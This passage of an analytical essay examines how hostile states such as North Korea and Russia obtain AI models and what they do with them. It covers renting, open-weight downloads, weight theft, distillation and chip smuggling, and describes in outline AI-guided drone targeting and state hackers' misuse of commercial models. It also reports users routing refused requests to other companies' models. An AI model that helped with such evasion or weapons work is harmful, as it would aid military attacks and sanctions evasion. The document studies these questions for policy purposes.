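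The first argument against military work is that the developer may have little control over how its model is used. Anthropic restricted the Pentagon's use of Claude only by contract. It had no technical means of enforcing the terms, could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not switch the model off. According to the CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites, American forces used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. Nothing suggests that they broke the terms, but Anthropic could not easily have found out if they had.

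Even a well-intentioned developer may be unable to control how its own system is used once a state has it. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also shows that a government can try to take a system that a company refuses to sell.

The other worry is an arms race. A rival government can see a targeting system but not its builders' motives, so a system meant for defence looks much like one meant for attack. The rival may respond by building more of its own, which can leave both countries less safe. It is hard to say how much any one contract adds to this, because the rival might have built the systems anyway.

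Self-defence seems to justify some military work, at least for a country that faces a real threat of attack. It much less clearly justifies a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Such a clause protects people only as well as the law does, and the government asking for it has a large say in what the law permits.

### What "hostile" has to mean

Michael called Anthropic hostile when it insisted on its terms and argued for them in public. If "hostile" means only that, it is useless for deciding who should have capable AI. If it means only that a developer wants to harm its opponents, Ukraine's drone makers are hostile from Russia's point of view. That description is accurate, but to judge whether anyone should try to stop a developer, we need to know who its opponents are and what it intends to do to them.

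In the sense the objection needs, a developer is hostile if it builds or adapts AI for ends that would be wrong whoever pursued them, such as attacking a country that has attacked nobody, killing civilians on a large scale, or making weapons that a treaty bans. When people worry about North Korea, they mean that it might use AI for such ends, not just that its opponents would prefer it to have worse software. A democracy can count as hostile under this definition, and a dictatorship's work on hospital software need not.

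The stronger sense also requires evidence about particular projects. North Korea's nuclear tests and Russia's invasion of Ukraine are good reasons to distrust either government with a capable model. They don't show that either government has obtained one, or that having one has made much difference to what it can do.

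## How hostile states obtain AI, and what can block each route

The objection's third premise is that a hostile government can get a capable model whatever well-meaning developers do. It has five main ways to try: using a company's service, downloading an open-weight model, taking someone else's model (by stealing the weights or by training a copy on the model's answers), training its own, and getting help from an ally. Well-meaning developers can do a good deal to block some of these routes and almost nothing to block others.

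### Renting from a company

The easiest way to use a leading model is to open an account. The user gets a model close to the best in existence for a small fraction of what it cost to build, but the company's safeguards still apply.

State-linked hackers were already using commercial AI models by early 2024. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), OpenAI announced that it and Microsoft had found five state-linked groups using its service, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups mostly sought help with ordinary tasks, such as translating technical papers, finding mistakes in code and drafting text for phishing emails. The North Korean group looked up defence experts in the Asia-Pacific region, and the Russian one researched satellite communications and radar imaging. OpenAI closed the accounts and judged that GPT-4, its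 best model at the time, gave hackers only "limited, incremental" help beyond what they could get from public tools without AI.

That judgment is now out of date. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some of which used Claude for skilled engineering. One group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a set of other missiles. It used Claude in place of human programmers to write guidance software. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

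Anthropic closed the accounts and found no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon. However, the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude, and closing an account does not remove what a customer has made with the model.

Safeguards seem to work best when the company has decided in advance exactly what to block. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher in a country where it doesn't offer Claude was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Its filters stop such work on the stronger models, so the researcher had spent weeks using some of the weakest ones, which Anthropic estimates gave mostly clerical help. Two other projects, on venoms and toxins, met little interference because Anthropic designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons, and the same research could lead to painkillers. Anthropic doesn't claim that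 any of these scientists meant harm. It concluded that filters alone can't separate good from bad uses of its best models in biology, and that it should offer those abilities only to vetted users.

Some banned users return, and others switch to another company's models. One platform that supplied Claude to virologists in countries without official access was running again within days of a ban, and its operator sent other companies' models the requests that Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly reports that more of the groups the company disrupted appeared to use several models. A ban by one company is therefore much more effective if the others act on the same information. Anthropic shared its findings about the platform with the other AI companies affected.

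All of this evidence comes from companies describing their own successes, so it leaves out any state programme that escaped detection. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but the number it missed is unknown. Still, safeguards did reach a missile programme, though too late to stop all of its work, which refutes the claim that a careful developer's safeguards never reach hostile users.

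Renting may also not give such users the most capable models. Apart from one case of copying, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, in the period. This could mean that the stronger safeguards on those models worked, that attackers didn't need models that capable, or that Anthropic missed the misuse.

### Downloading a model

Anthropic banned a customer who had used Claude to build software for planning how to jam radars and suppress air defences. The customer was apparently a Chinese defence researcher with links to the army's Academy of Military Sciences. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The software was also connected to another model, presumably an open-weight one, running on an internal network, and the ban left that model in place.

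Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese military researchers had used an early version of Llama, an open-weight model made by the American company Meta, to build a military tool. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them on people who already had the weights.

Running a downloaded model doesn't always require expensive hardware. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year. The strongest open-weight models need more expensive servers, but any government could afford them.

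In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On an index that combines many tests, the gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Seven months earlier, Epoch had estimated the lag at about three months, so it isn't clear that the gap is closing.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The strongest open-weight model in the study, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For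 most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

These figures may understate how far ahead the very best models are. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, still performed significantly below the newest frontier models in a joint evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). By October, Epoch AI put the gap on cyber tasks at six to seven months.

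A lag in months doesn't measure how dangerous the trailing model is, though. Researchers at Epoch AI used the next version of Z.ai's model, GLM-5.3, to study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned such fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A hostile state would find that capability useful even if a better model existed.

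The safeguards on these models offer little protection. AISI's testers found that refusals barely hindered their work. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and offensive operations without refusing.

Only the developer deciding whether to publish a model can block this route, and only before publishing it. It can keep the weights private or leave dangerous material out of the training data. Together, open releases keep free models only a few months behind the frontier, though each publisher can reasonably say that its own release makes little difference because a similar model is already available. No single company, including Anthropic, can change that through its own restraint, especially since the strongest open-weight models in these tests came from Chinese companies.

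### Stealing the weights

A state that stole a frontier model's weights would get the newest model without delay and could remove any of its safeguards. It would need hackers or an insider to steal the weights, and enough hardware to run the model.

A well-meaning developer with poor security could end up supplying a hostile state through theft. The developer has more power to block this route than any other, because it decides where the weights are stored, who can reach them and how closely it watches those people. But ordinary corporate security may not be enough. In 2024, the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and proposed five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states even when the theft is their top priority. A company is unlikely to reach that level without help from its own government.

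Little public evidence shows how often states try to steal AI models. In early 2026, Google had not seen state hacking groups attack frontier models directly, according to TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage*. This is mildly reassuring, but it is one company's experience, and some thefts may go unnoticed.

### Copying a model from its answers

Google saw frequent attempts by private companies and researchers to copy its models without access to their weights. The technique, known as distillation, involves asking a strong model many questions and training another model on the answers, so that it learns to respond in a similar way. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but companies object when a competitor does it without permission.

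In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI accused people at or linked to Moonshot of this. Anthropic said Moonshot had sent it almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI described a July campaign to extract the hidden reasoning its models produce while working through a task. It counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users over two days, and said it had completely stopped the campaign by 28 July.

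These accusations come from competitors. OpenAI wasn't sure that a single group was behind all the activity, and it said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded. Moonshot had already denied in July that it created Kimi K3 by distillation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, of copying.

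Even successful distillation gives less than stealing the model. The copier needs a decent model to start with and the chips to train it further, and the copy learns only what the original's answers reveal. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 trails so far behind on the hardest hacking tasks. This is speculation, but it fits the idea that imitating good answers is easier than acquiring the skill behind them.

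Hostile states can benefit from Moonshot's work because it publishes its weights, though Moonshot itself is a commercial company, and copying a competitor's product doesn't make it a hostile developer in the relevant sense. If distillation helps a publisher catch up, every state that downloads the resulting model benefits, including states that could never have trained it themselves. A closed developer that prevents distillation may therefore lengthen the open-weight lag somewhat. It can close fraudulent accounts, reveal less of its models' reasoning, and warn other companies. But it has to show its models' answers to paying customers, and it can't take back the ones a copier has already saved.

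### Training a model from scratch

A state that trained its own model would not depend on anyone else's terms or release dates, but it would need data, skilled staff and a very large number of chips. Of these, chips are the easiest for other governments to control.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ basic arithmetic operations, though it labels the figure speculative. Its figure for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, is 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many. Yet the two models' scores on Epoch AI's index are close, at 150 and 148, and the margins of error overlap.

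Suppose a state has 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in real training. At that rate, the 2,000 chips would finish a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's in about 12 weeks. A run the size of GPT-5's would take more than two and a half years, and by then the leading models would be more advanced.

So a chip shortage is a serious obstacle to building a frontier model, but a much smaller obstacle to building one that is several months behind. The calculation understates the difficulty of the smaller project because it leaves out failed runs, experiments and the need for skilled researchers. Moonshot employs some of the best AI researchers in China. North Korea would find it harder to assemble such a team, and these numbers are not evidence that it could do what Moonshot did just by acquiring the same chips.

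The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has both tightened and loosened the rules over that time. It imposes broader bans on Russia and North Korea. Smugglers evade some of these controls. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a China-linked network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and similar chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 chips, over twice as many as in the example. A state can therefore still train AI under export controls, but if it has to smuggle its chips, it pays more, waits longer and risks losing the shipment. It would also struggle to obtain the tens or hundreds of thousands of chips that frontier developers use.

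AI developers can do little to block this route. They can keep their training methods secret and support export controls, but governments and chip makers decide who gets the hardware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how Google disables the accounts of state hackers who misuse its Gemini models. But Google concedes that it cannot directly stop attackers from developing their own AI tools.

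### Help from an ally

An ally could give a hostile state resources such as model weights, chips, access to data centres or trained engineers, if that state has something the ally wants in return. Russia and North Korea agreed to cooperate on AI, among other fields, in the partnership treaty they signed in June 2024. The treaty is not evidence that either has given the other a model, but much of what allies share would stay secret.

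The record is clearer about ordinary goods. In one case Anthropic disclosed, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong who could supply European-made products. The customers were probably the Russian government and defence industry, and the manager's briefings described the plan as a way around European trade controls. The goods included magnetic sensors and oxygen systems for aircrew, not AI chips. The intermediaries appear to have been businesses, so the case doesn't prove that the Chinese government was helping. But it does show that an embargo by one group of countries is weaker when companies elsewhere are willing to sell.

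An ally's help may matter less than one would expect for obtaining general-purpose models. North Korea doesn't need China's permission to download a Chinese open-weight model. Help would matter more for things that aren't publicly available, such as large numbers of chips, military data, or software built for a particular weapon.

A well-meaning developer has no say in whether the ally shares AI unless the ally got the technology from that developer. Other governments can threaten the ally with sanctions or offer it something better. The ally may also have its own reasons to refuse, since a model that can break into American networks can probably break into Chinese ones too.

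### How much of the premise survives

The delays in this table are rough, and the figures for open-weight models are the only ones that anyone has measured systematically.

| Route | Capability gained | Delay behind the frontier | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial service | A strong model, with refusals and monitoring | Little or none, though companies may withhold their best models | The company, especially if others ban the same users |
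| Open-weight download | A complete model whose safeguards the user can remove | About four months in general; four to seven on cyber tasks | The publisher or its government, before release |
| Theft of weights | The complete stolen model | None, if the thief takes the newest model | The developer, with its government's help against the strongest states |
| Distillation | A partial imitation, for those who can already train models | Unknown, probably some months | The developer, in part |
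| Own training | Whatever the state's chips and staff allow | Months for leading Chinese companies; probably much longer for North Korea | Governments and chip makers |
| Help from an ally | Whatever the ally will share | At least as long as the ally's own | The ally, and governments with influence over it |

The premise is largely true for capability that is some months old. A hostile state can download a strong model today, and Anthropic and OpenAI can't prevent that by being careful. If all the leading publishers stopped releasing models for download, or their governments made them stop, hostile states would keep the models they have but would need another way to get better ones.

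The premise is much weaker for frontier models. A state can rent one, with the company monitoring its use, or try to steal one. Training one takes more chips than most states can get. Developers' security and governments' export controls make a real difference here, although nobody outside the companies can be sure that every attempted theft has failed.

Narrow military systems are the easiest for a hostile state to obtain, since many of them need nothing close to a frontier model. Urbina's team ran its search for poisons on a 2015 Mac. According to Anthropic, a small team of Russian freelancers trained software to recognise military targets using footage of the fighting in Ukraine and a rented graphics processor. They intended it for attack drones that could choose targets without a human decision. The team used Claude to write much of the code, so the ban probably slowed it down. But software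 like this has to be small enough to run on a drone, and neither export controls on the most advanced chips nor good security at a frontier developer would stop a state from building it.

What a hostile state can get also changes over time. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the leading models, a capability that only a few companies have now could be free to download within a year. Careful developers can delay that, giving others time to prepare defences, but they can't prevent it unless the publishers of open-weight models hold back too.

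## North Korea: what it has been shown to do with AI

North Korea was the first country Eric Schmidt named when he described the states he feared, and people who make the objection often use it as their example. By late 2026 there was a fair amount of evidence about what it does with AI, but most of that evidence concerns jobs and money. Public information about its AI weapons comes almost entirely from its state media, and some widely repeated claims about its hackers are inferred from how skilled their attacks look. So for each programme we need to know whether the claim is based on evidence outsiders have examined, on the government's word alone, or on an analyst's inference.

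### A small research base

North Korean scientists have worked on AI since the 1990s, often on ordinary problems such as forecasting drought and air pollution. The government set up an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research*. (38 North covers the country for the Stimson Center, an American think tank.) Many universities have added AI programmes since 2018, and one company advertises surveillance cameras that use neural networks.

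Two studies from 2022 give an idea of the range of North Korea's AI work. In one, nuclear scientists at Kim Il Sung University used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters candidate solutions and keeps the best, to arrange the fuel in a reactor. A good arrangement stops individual rods from overheating and gets more power out of the fuel. The work appears civilian, but the same scientists also study how fuel changes as a reactor uses it up. Used fuel contains plutonium, so 38 North thinks their work is worth watching.

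The other study was about war games. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The program earned rewards for winning the battle, landing a larger share of its shells on the enemy, and surviving longer. 38 North infers from the shells that the study was aimed at small-scale artillery fights. The study also cited a paper on simulated air combat whose lead author has links to a Chinese military institution. Still, 38 North calls the simulations embryonic, and a journal article is not evidence that any North Korean commander has used one.

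North Korea publishes very little AI research. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* describes a search of an international database for papers containing any of about 800 AI-related terms. North Korean researchers published 161 such papers between 2017 and 2023, which put the country 145th out of 160. Chinese researchers published about 860,000. The count leaves out North Korea's domestic journals, including the one that published the war game study. It also includes papers that have little to do with AI, because some of the search terms are general statistical ones.

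Chinese institutions took part in roughly 70 of the papers, although UN sanctions have prohibited scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea since late 2016. One paper also had a co-author at a university in Detroit. It was about controlling the motors in industrial robots, a type of motor that drones can also use. That project may have finished before the ban. 38 North found no indication that any of the collaborations had a direct military application.

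There is less evidence about Research Center 227, which reportedly belongs to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the military intelligence agency that runs many of North Korea's hackers. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* qualifies its mention of the centre with "reporting suggests". *The Offline Turn* (cyberwarrior76, 2026), a newsletter analysis, traces the details to DTEX, a security firm, and Daily NK, a news outlet with sources inside the country. They report that Kim Jong Un ordered the centre's creation in February 2025 and that it opened on 9 March with about 90 specialists, who develop tools for the hackers but don't carry out attacks themselves. The centre probably exists, but no public evidence connects it to any particular attack.

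### Drones and missiles

According to state media, Kim Jong Un ordered the mass production of suicide attack drones in November 2024. He watched tests of AI-equipped versions in March 2025, and that September he called AI a top priority in modernising weapons. *Kim Jong Un urges drone dominance as North Korea fires missiles, rockets* (2026) reports these events and also covers the exhibition he attended on 29 October 2026.

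North Korea exhibited more than 30 types of drone, and its army fired at mock-ups of South Korean guard posts, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea showcases drone strikes, rocket fire* (2026). Kim Jong Un told the country's scientists to go all out for "miraculous results" in unmanned aircraft and AI for defence. In *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, Kim Sang-bae, a professor of political science at Seoul National University, writes that North Korea demonstrated small AI models in drones, rocket launchers and cruise missiles. He doesn't explain how anyone outside the country could confirm that the models were there.

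Automatic target recognition would probably be the most useful addition to a cruise missile. Without it, a missile navigates to a set of coordinates using motion sensors, satellite signals or a comparison of the ground below with a stored map, and hits whatever is there when it arrives. Target recognition adds a camera or radar and a model trained on images of the intended targets. Near the end of the flight, the model searches the scene for a target, such as a mobile rocket launcher, and the missile steers towards the best match.

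A missile of this kind can hit a launcher that has moved a short distance since someone chose the coordinates. It can also correct a navigation error after the enemy jams the satellite signals, and it doesn't need a radio link to an operator, which the enemy could jam too. But a decoy or a civilian lorry may match the training images better than the real launcher does, and without the link nobody can call the missile off.

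It is very hard to tell from a photograph whether a weapon has this ability. RBC-Ukraine's *Військова революція в КНДР* describes state media pictures from the March 2025 tests that show a drone homing in on a tank-shaped target and exploding. A person could have steered the drone by video, or it could have flown to coordinates entered beforehand. Recovered wreckage, or a trial in which outsiders moved the targets, would be much better evidence.

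La Nouvelle Tribune's *Corée du Nord : l'armée s'entraîne à frapper des chars américains* (2026) reports a North Korean claim that its drones have reached 100 per cent accuracy. That figure means little unless we know how many drones flew and who placed the targets.

Outside observers have been cautious. At the March 2025 event, North Korea also showed a new early-warning aircraft, and South Korea's military said the aircraft's capabilities were unclear. In its survey of AI research, 38 North warned that the country's secrecy and isolation make estimates of its AI abilities "extremely speculative". Its later article describes some of the military projects as at an early stage.

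The claims are plausible, though. The Russian freelancers described earlier trained target-recognition software, and North Korea has far more people and money than they did. Kim Sang-bae writes that the country reportedly uses older server chips, consumer graphics cards and phone processors to analyse reconnaissance images, track targets and control unmanned vehicles. At least some of its drones can probably recognise a tank, but it is unknown how often they would find a real one under camouflage and in bad weather.

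### Getting and keeping jobs

The best evidence that AI gives North Korea an ability it lacked comes from its large force of IT workers, who take remote jobs with foreign companies under false identities and send much of their pay home. 38 North reports that an investigator observed one of them in an interview with an AI company. The worker copied the live subtitles of the interviewer's questions into a language model and used its replies to answer. The interview seemed to go well, and about 20 other companies expressed interest in the worker that day, all for AI development jobs.

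Workers also use models to write CVs for particular jobs. From the third quarter of 2025, investigators saw more of them using deepfakes, which are AI-made images or voices that imitate a real or invented person. Some men adopted female voices.

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that North Korean workers had used Claude to invent professional identities, pass technical tests and, once hired, do the engineering work at large American companies. According to cyberwarrior76's summary of the disclosure, the workers could not otherwise write basic code or communicate professionally in English. If that is right, AI sped up the scheme and also let the state put people into jobs they could not have done without it.

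Anthropic was describing users of its own product and could see only what they typed, so a worker who asked the model for help with everything may still have been able to work without it. But the security firm Expel also found dependence on AI in a group of North Korean operators, who could not write code without it and stole about $12 million in three months.

The state gains more than wages from these workers. Some have permission to steal their employers' intellectual property, and some seek out jobs at AI companies, where they get training as well as access. So a careful AI developer could be paying a North Korean engineer, and its safeguards against outside users wouldn't help. 38 North also notes that the income pays for ports and other infrastructure as well as weapons.

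AI's effect on North Korea's best operators is less clear. In February 2026, Google's analysts said they had not seen state hackers of any country gain abilities that fundamentally change the threat. That judgment suggests that, up to then, AI had helped North Korea's weaker operators more than its best ones. Models have improved since, so the judgment may already be out of date.

### The Binance theft

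On 29 October 2026, the day of the drone exhibition, thieves took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in what may be the largest theft in history. Two days later the FBI attributed it to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group that it also blames for a $1.5 billion theft in 2025. North Korea denies involvement. Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying, "We don't know if it's North Korea."

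Binance's initial report, as summarised in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), supports a narrower claim than many people's assumption that AI had made the theft possible. In June, an engineer who was trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered file. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned what he did and who his colleagues were. In September, they infected a second employee's computer through a fake job interview that included a video meeting with the head of a company that didn't exist, according to *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer* (2026).

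On 20 October, the attackers used that second computer and an AI tool that Binance runs for its staff to take over the machines of two other engineers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to reach the wallets.

AI therefore did play a part, according to the victim, but it was Binance's own AI, so the attackers didn't need to rent, download or steal a model. An AI tool with access to many computers inside a company is useful to intruders as well as to staff. Keeping North Korea away from AI models would not have removed this weakness, though tighter limits on what the tool could access might have.

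We can only infer whether the attackers also used AI of their own. Nick Carlsen of TRM Labs, a firm that investigates cryptocurrency crime, thinks the group's novel techniques suggest that it makes ample use of AI, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* (2026). He may well be right, but the same article describes TraderTraitor as perhaps a dozen elite hackers whom the state has groomed from an early age, and people like that also invent new techniques without AI. The FBI statement quoted in TechRadar's *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* (2026) names the group and describes how it is laundering the money, but doesn't mention AI.

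The theft matters for the weapons programmes either way. Binance says it has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, which leaves the thieves with roughly $3.5 billion. The total stolen was worth nearly a fifth of North Korea's estimated annual economic output. In 2024, United Nations experts said that cyber theft and other illicit finance could be funding about 40 per cent of the country's programmes for weapons of mass destruction. If AI makes such thefts even slightly more frequent, that may help North Korea's missile programme more than using AI to guide the missiles does.

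### Language models on Kimsuky's own server

Kimsuky, another hacking group under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, has spied on diplomats, academics and security specialists for years. On 9 August 2026, the South Korean security firm Genians published evidence that the group had run language models on a server it used to control its attacks.

The firm studied the server's logs for months and found traces of three programs for running models locally. The server held a pair of key files that one program creates when first started, so the group had run it, not only downloaded it. Another program had produced the database it creates when a user connects a model to documents, which the model can then search before answering. Genians thinks Kimsuky could use this feature to find valuable information in stolen files. The group had also collected speech-to-text software, components for building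 AI agents into its own programs, and a folder of Korean-language tutorials.

Genians judged that Kimsuky was still learning how to build other people's models into its attacks, and the tutorials are good evidence of this. Genians found no large training datasets and no files of the kind fine-tuning produces, so it saw no sign that the group had trained a model of its own.

Genians found a request on the operator's clipboard to check some material for wallet details and passwords, but could not confirm that anyone had submitted it to an AI service. Even so, cyberwarrior76 treats the request as evidence that the group already uses AI to sort stolen data.

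All of this rests on the work of one company, which sells software for detecting such attacks. Reuters, whose report ran in The Straits Times as *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyber attacks, report says*, warned that the findings had not been independently verified. However, the evidence is detailed, and some of it would be hard to fake or misread. For example, the operators kept North Korean spellings even where they had gone back to correct their typing.

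The group's finished work was less impressive than the material it had been reading. Genians' *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys* (2026) examines 29 documents from attacks in August, only 11 of them distinct, that were meant for victims to open while malware installed itself. The metadata of some documents named an AI coding agent. AI had made the documents quick to produce, but the text still had "(temporary value)" in places where a real figure belonged, so apparently nobody had proofread it.

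### Why a ban doesn't reach the server

OpenAI and Anthropic can ban a hacker from ChatGPT or Claude because every request passes through their computers. When a published model runs on Kimsuky's server, the developer never sees the requests and has no account to close.

When hackers run AI models locally, the public also learns less about what they do. Much of what outsiders know about how North Korean hackers use AI comes from reports by companies that read the conversations in accounts they had banned. Nobody publishes such reports about a private server unless investigators get into its logs, as Genians did.

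cyberwarrior76 regards the move to local models as a response to two years of bans. This is plausible, but the group had another good reason, which Genians mentions: a spy agency would rather not send stolen documents to an American company. The two motives are hard to tell apart from the outside.

Kimsuky also still used commercial services. The logs show an operator writing a technical question in Korean, translating it into English and entering it into ChatGPT. Others in the group used Cursor, a commercial coding tool. They presumably found these services better or more convenient than what they could run themselves, and as long as that is true, a ban still hinders them somewhat.

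### Chips, electricity and allies

None of the documented cases involves a language model that North Korea built. Kim Sang-bae thinks the country cannot develop cutting-edge models because it lacks advanced chips and is short of data and electricity.

North Korea's thefts could cover the cost of the 2,000 H100 chips in the earlier example, which would be enough for a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's. The chips would cost about $60 million, under 2 per cent of what the Binance thieves kept. They would need about three megawatts of power, including cooling, which even a country with frequent power cuts can supply to a project its leader cares about. Powering a frontier data centre would be much harder, because it can need hundreds of megawatts.

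Money is no longer much of an obstacle to a modest project. Smuggling the chips and finding experienced researchers would still be difficult, but North Korea could avoid the smuggling by renting chips through a cloud computing service. 38 North warned that sanctions and export controls leave this gap because they deal mainly with physical goods, and it recommended that cloud companies screen their customers more carefully. It also noted that North Korea could take a foreign civilian model that recognises objects from the air and retrain it to recognise military ones.

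Russia may help North Korea most by providing data for weapons. According to South Korean intelligence, North Korea has sent more than 16,000 personnel to support Russia's war in Ukraine since October 2024, and they have gained experience of drone and electronic warfare. Footage from that war would be good training material for target recognition, though it is only a guess that North Korea has used any.

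According to Kim Sang-bae, a sanctions-monitoring team reported in May 2025 that Russia had supplied North Korea with air defence systems and electronic warfare equipment. Analysts at two American institutes say North Koreans may learn to mass-produce long-range drones at a Russian factory. Both kinds of help would be valuable, but neither is a transfer of AI models or chips.

China has mostly contributed research, through the joint papers and the training of North Korean scientists at Chinese universities. Kim Sang-bae writes that North Korea reportedly became more interested in working with China on AI after the American air strikes on Iran. That interest may not lead to a deal, because China may not want its neighbour to have better weapons.

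North Korea can get a lot of AI capability for cyber operations without asking either ally. According to Kim Sang-bae, Microsoft reported in October 2026 that two North Korean groups had carried out attacks with Artex, an open-source AI agent framework for security work that anyone can download for free.

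## Russia: what it has been shown to do with AI

In September 2017, Vladimir Putin told students in a "science lesson" for the start of the Russian school year that whoever becomes the leader in AI will be "the ruler of the world" (Meyer, 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). People who fear hostile states still quote the remark as a statement of intent. But Putin also said that it was strongly undesirable for anyone to have a monopoly on AI, and he promised to share Russian know-how with other countries (SBS, 2017, *Putin*). He also predicted that drones would fight future wars, and that a country that lost its drones to the enemy's would have to surrender.

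Nine years later, Russia isn't close to leading in AI. Its national AI strategy, which the government adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024, names the United States and China as the leaders and doesn't present Russia as their rival in frontier research. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Bondar (2026) concludes that Russia mostly adapts models developed in other countries. Putin was closer to being right about drones. Russia now launches small attack drones by the thousand, and some of them can finish an attack without an operator.

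The evidence about Russia's AI weapons is much better than the evidence about North Korea's, which outsiders know about mainly from state media. Russian drones crash in Ukraine, where specialists take them apart. However, most of those specialists work with Ukraine's military or intelligence services, which have an interest in tighter sanctions. Their claims about which parts a drone contained are also easier to check than their claims about what it did without an operator.

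### The last few seconds

The pilot of a small attack drone usually watches video from its camera and sends back commands by radio. The link tends to fail just before the drone reaches its target, because defenders put jammers near whatever they want to protect, and hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends. A drone that can't guide itself will then probably miss.

Machine vision gets round this by letting the drone steer itself. While the picture is still good, the operator marks a target on the screen, and software on the drone stores that patch of the image. In each new frame, the software looks for the best match near the target's last position, measures how far it has drifted from the drone's line of flight, and adjusts the controls to close the gap. This happens many times a second, so the drone can follow a moving lorry. The tracking and steering don't need a radio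 link, so if jamming cuts it, the drone keeps correcting its course until impact.

Earlier AI guidance covered only the last few hundred metres of a drone's flight, according to Antena 3's *Minicomputere fabricate de Nvidia alimentează dronele cu inteligență artificială ale Moscovei*, which relays New York Times reporting. At 120 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in nine seconds.

Software of this kind can follow a target without identifying it. Bondar describes the guidance in the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, as following contrast and movement, with no ability to distinguish an armoured vehicle from anything else. A person has already identified the target. Choosing a target is harder because the software has to recognise types of object, and a mistake can send the drone at the wrong thing.

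### What was inside the drones

The Molniya drone began as a garage project by civilian engineers and volunteers, and the Russian government paid to mass-produce it after it worked at the front. It has a plywood body and foam wings. The earliest version reportedly cost about $300, while a reconnaissance version with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000. The Lancet, a more sophisticated Russian attack drone, costs around $50,000. Bondar writes that every mass-produced Molniya now has basic machine-vision guidance.

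The Lancet's guidance may have a civilian origin. An operator told Russian television that during the final approach he can switch on a feature called "Ira", which takes over and refines the aim. Bondar found software with a similar name, IRRA, in the civilian catalogue of the Lancet's manufacturer, ZALA Aero. It helps drones inspect energy infrastructure and spot fires. The similar name is weak evidence that the two share code, though it would be odd for one company to write separate systems for much the same task. There is also some reason to doubt Russian accounts of the Lancet. When ZALA Aero publicised a strike on a fast Ukrainian sea drone, Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person had steered the Lancet all the way to the target.

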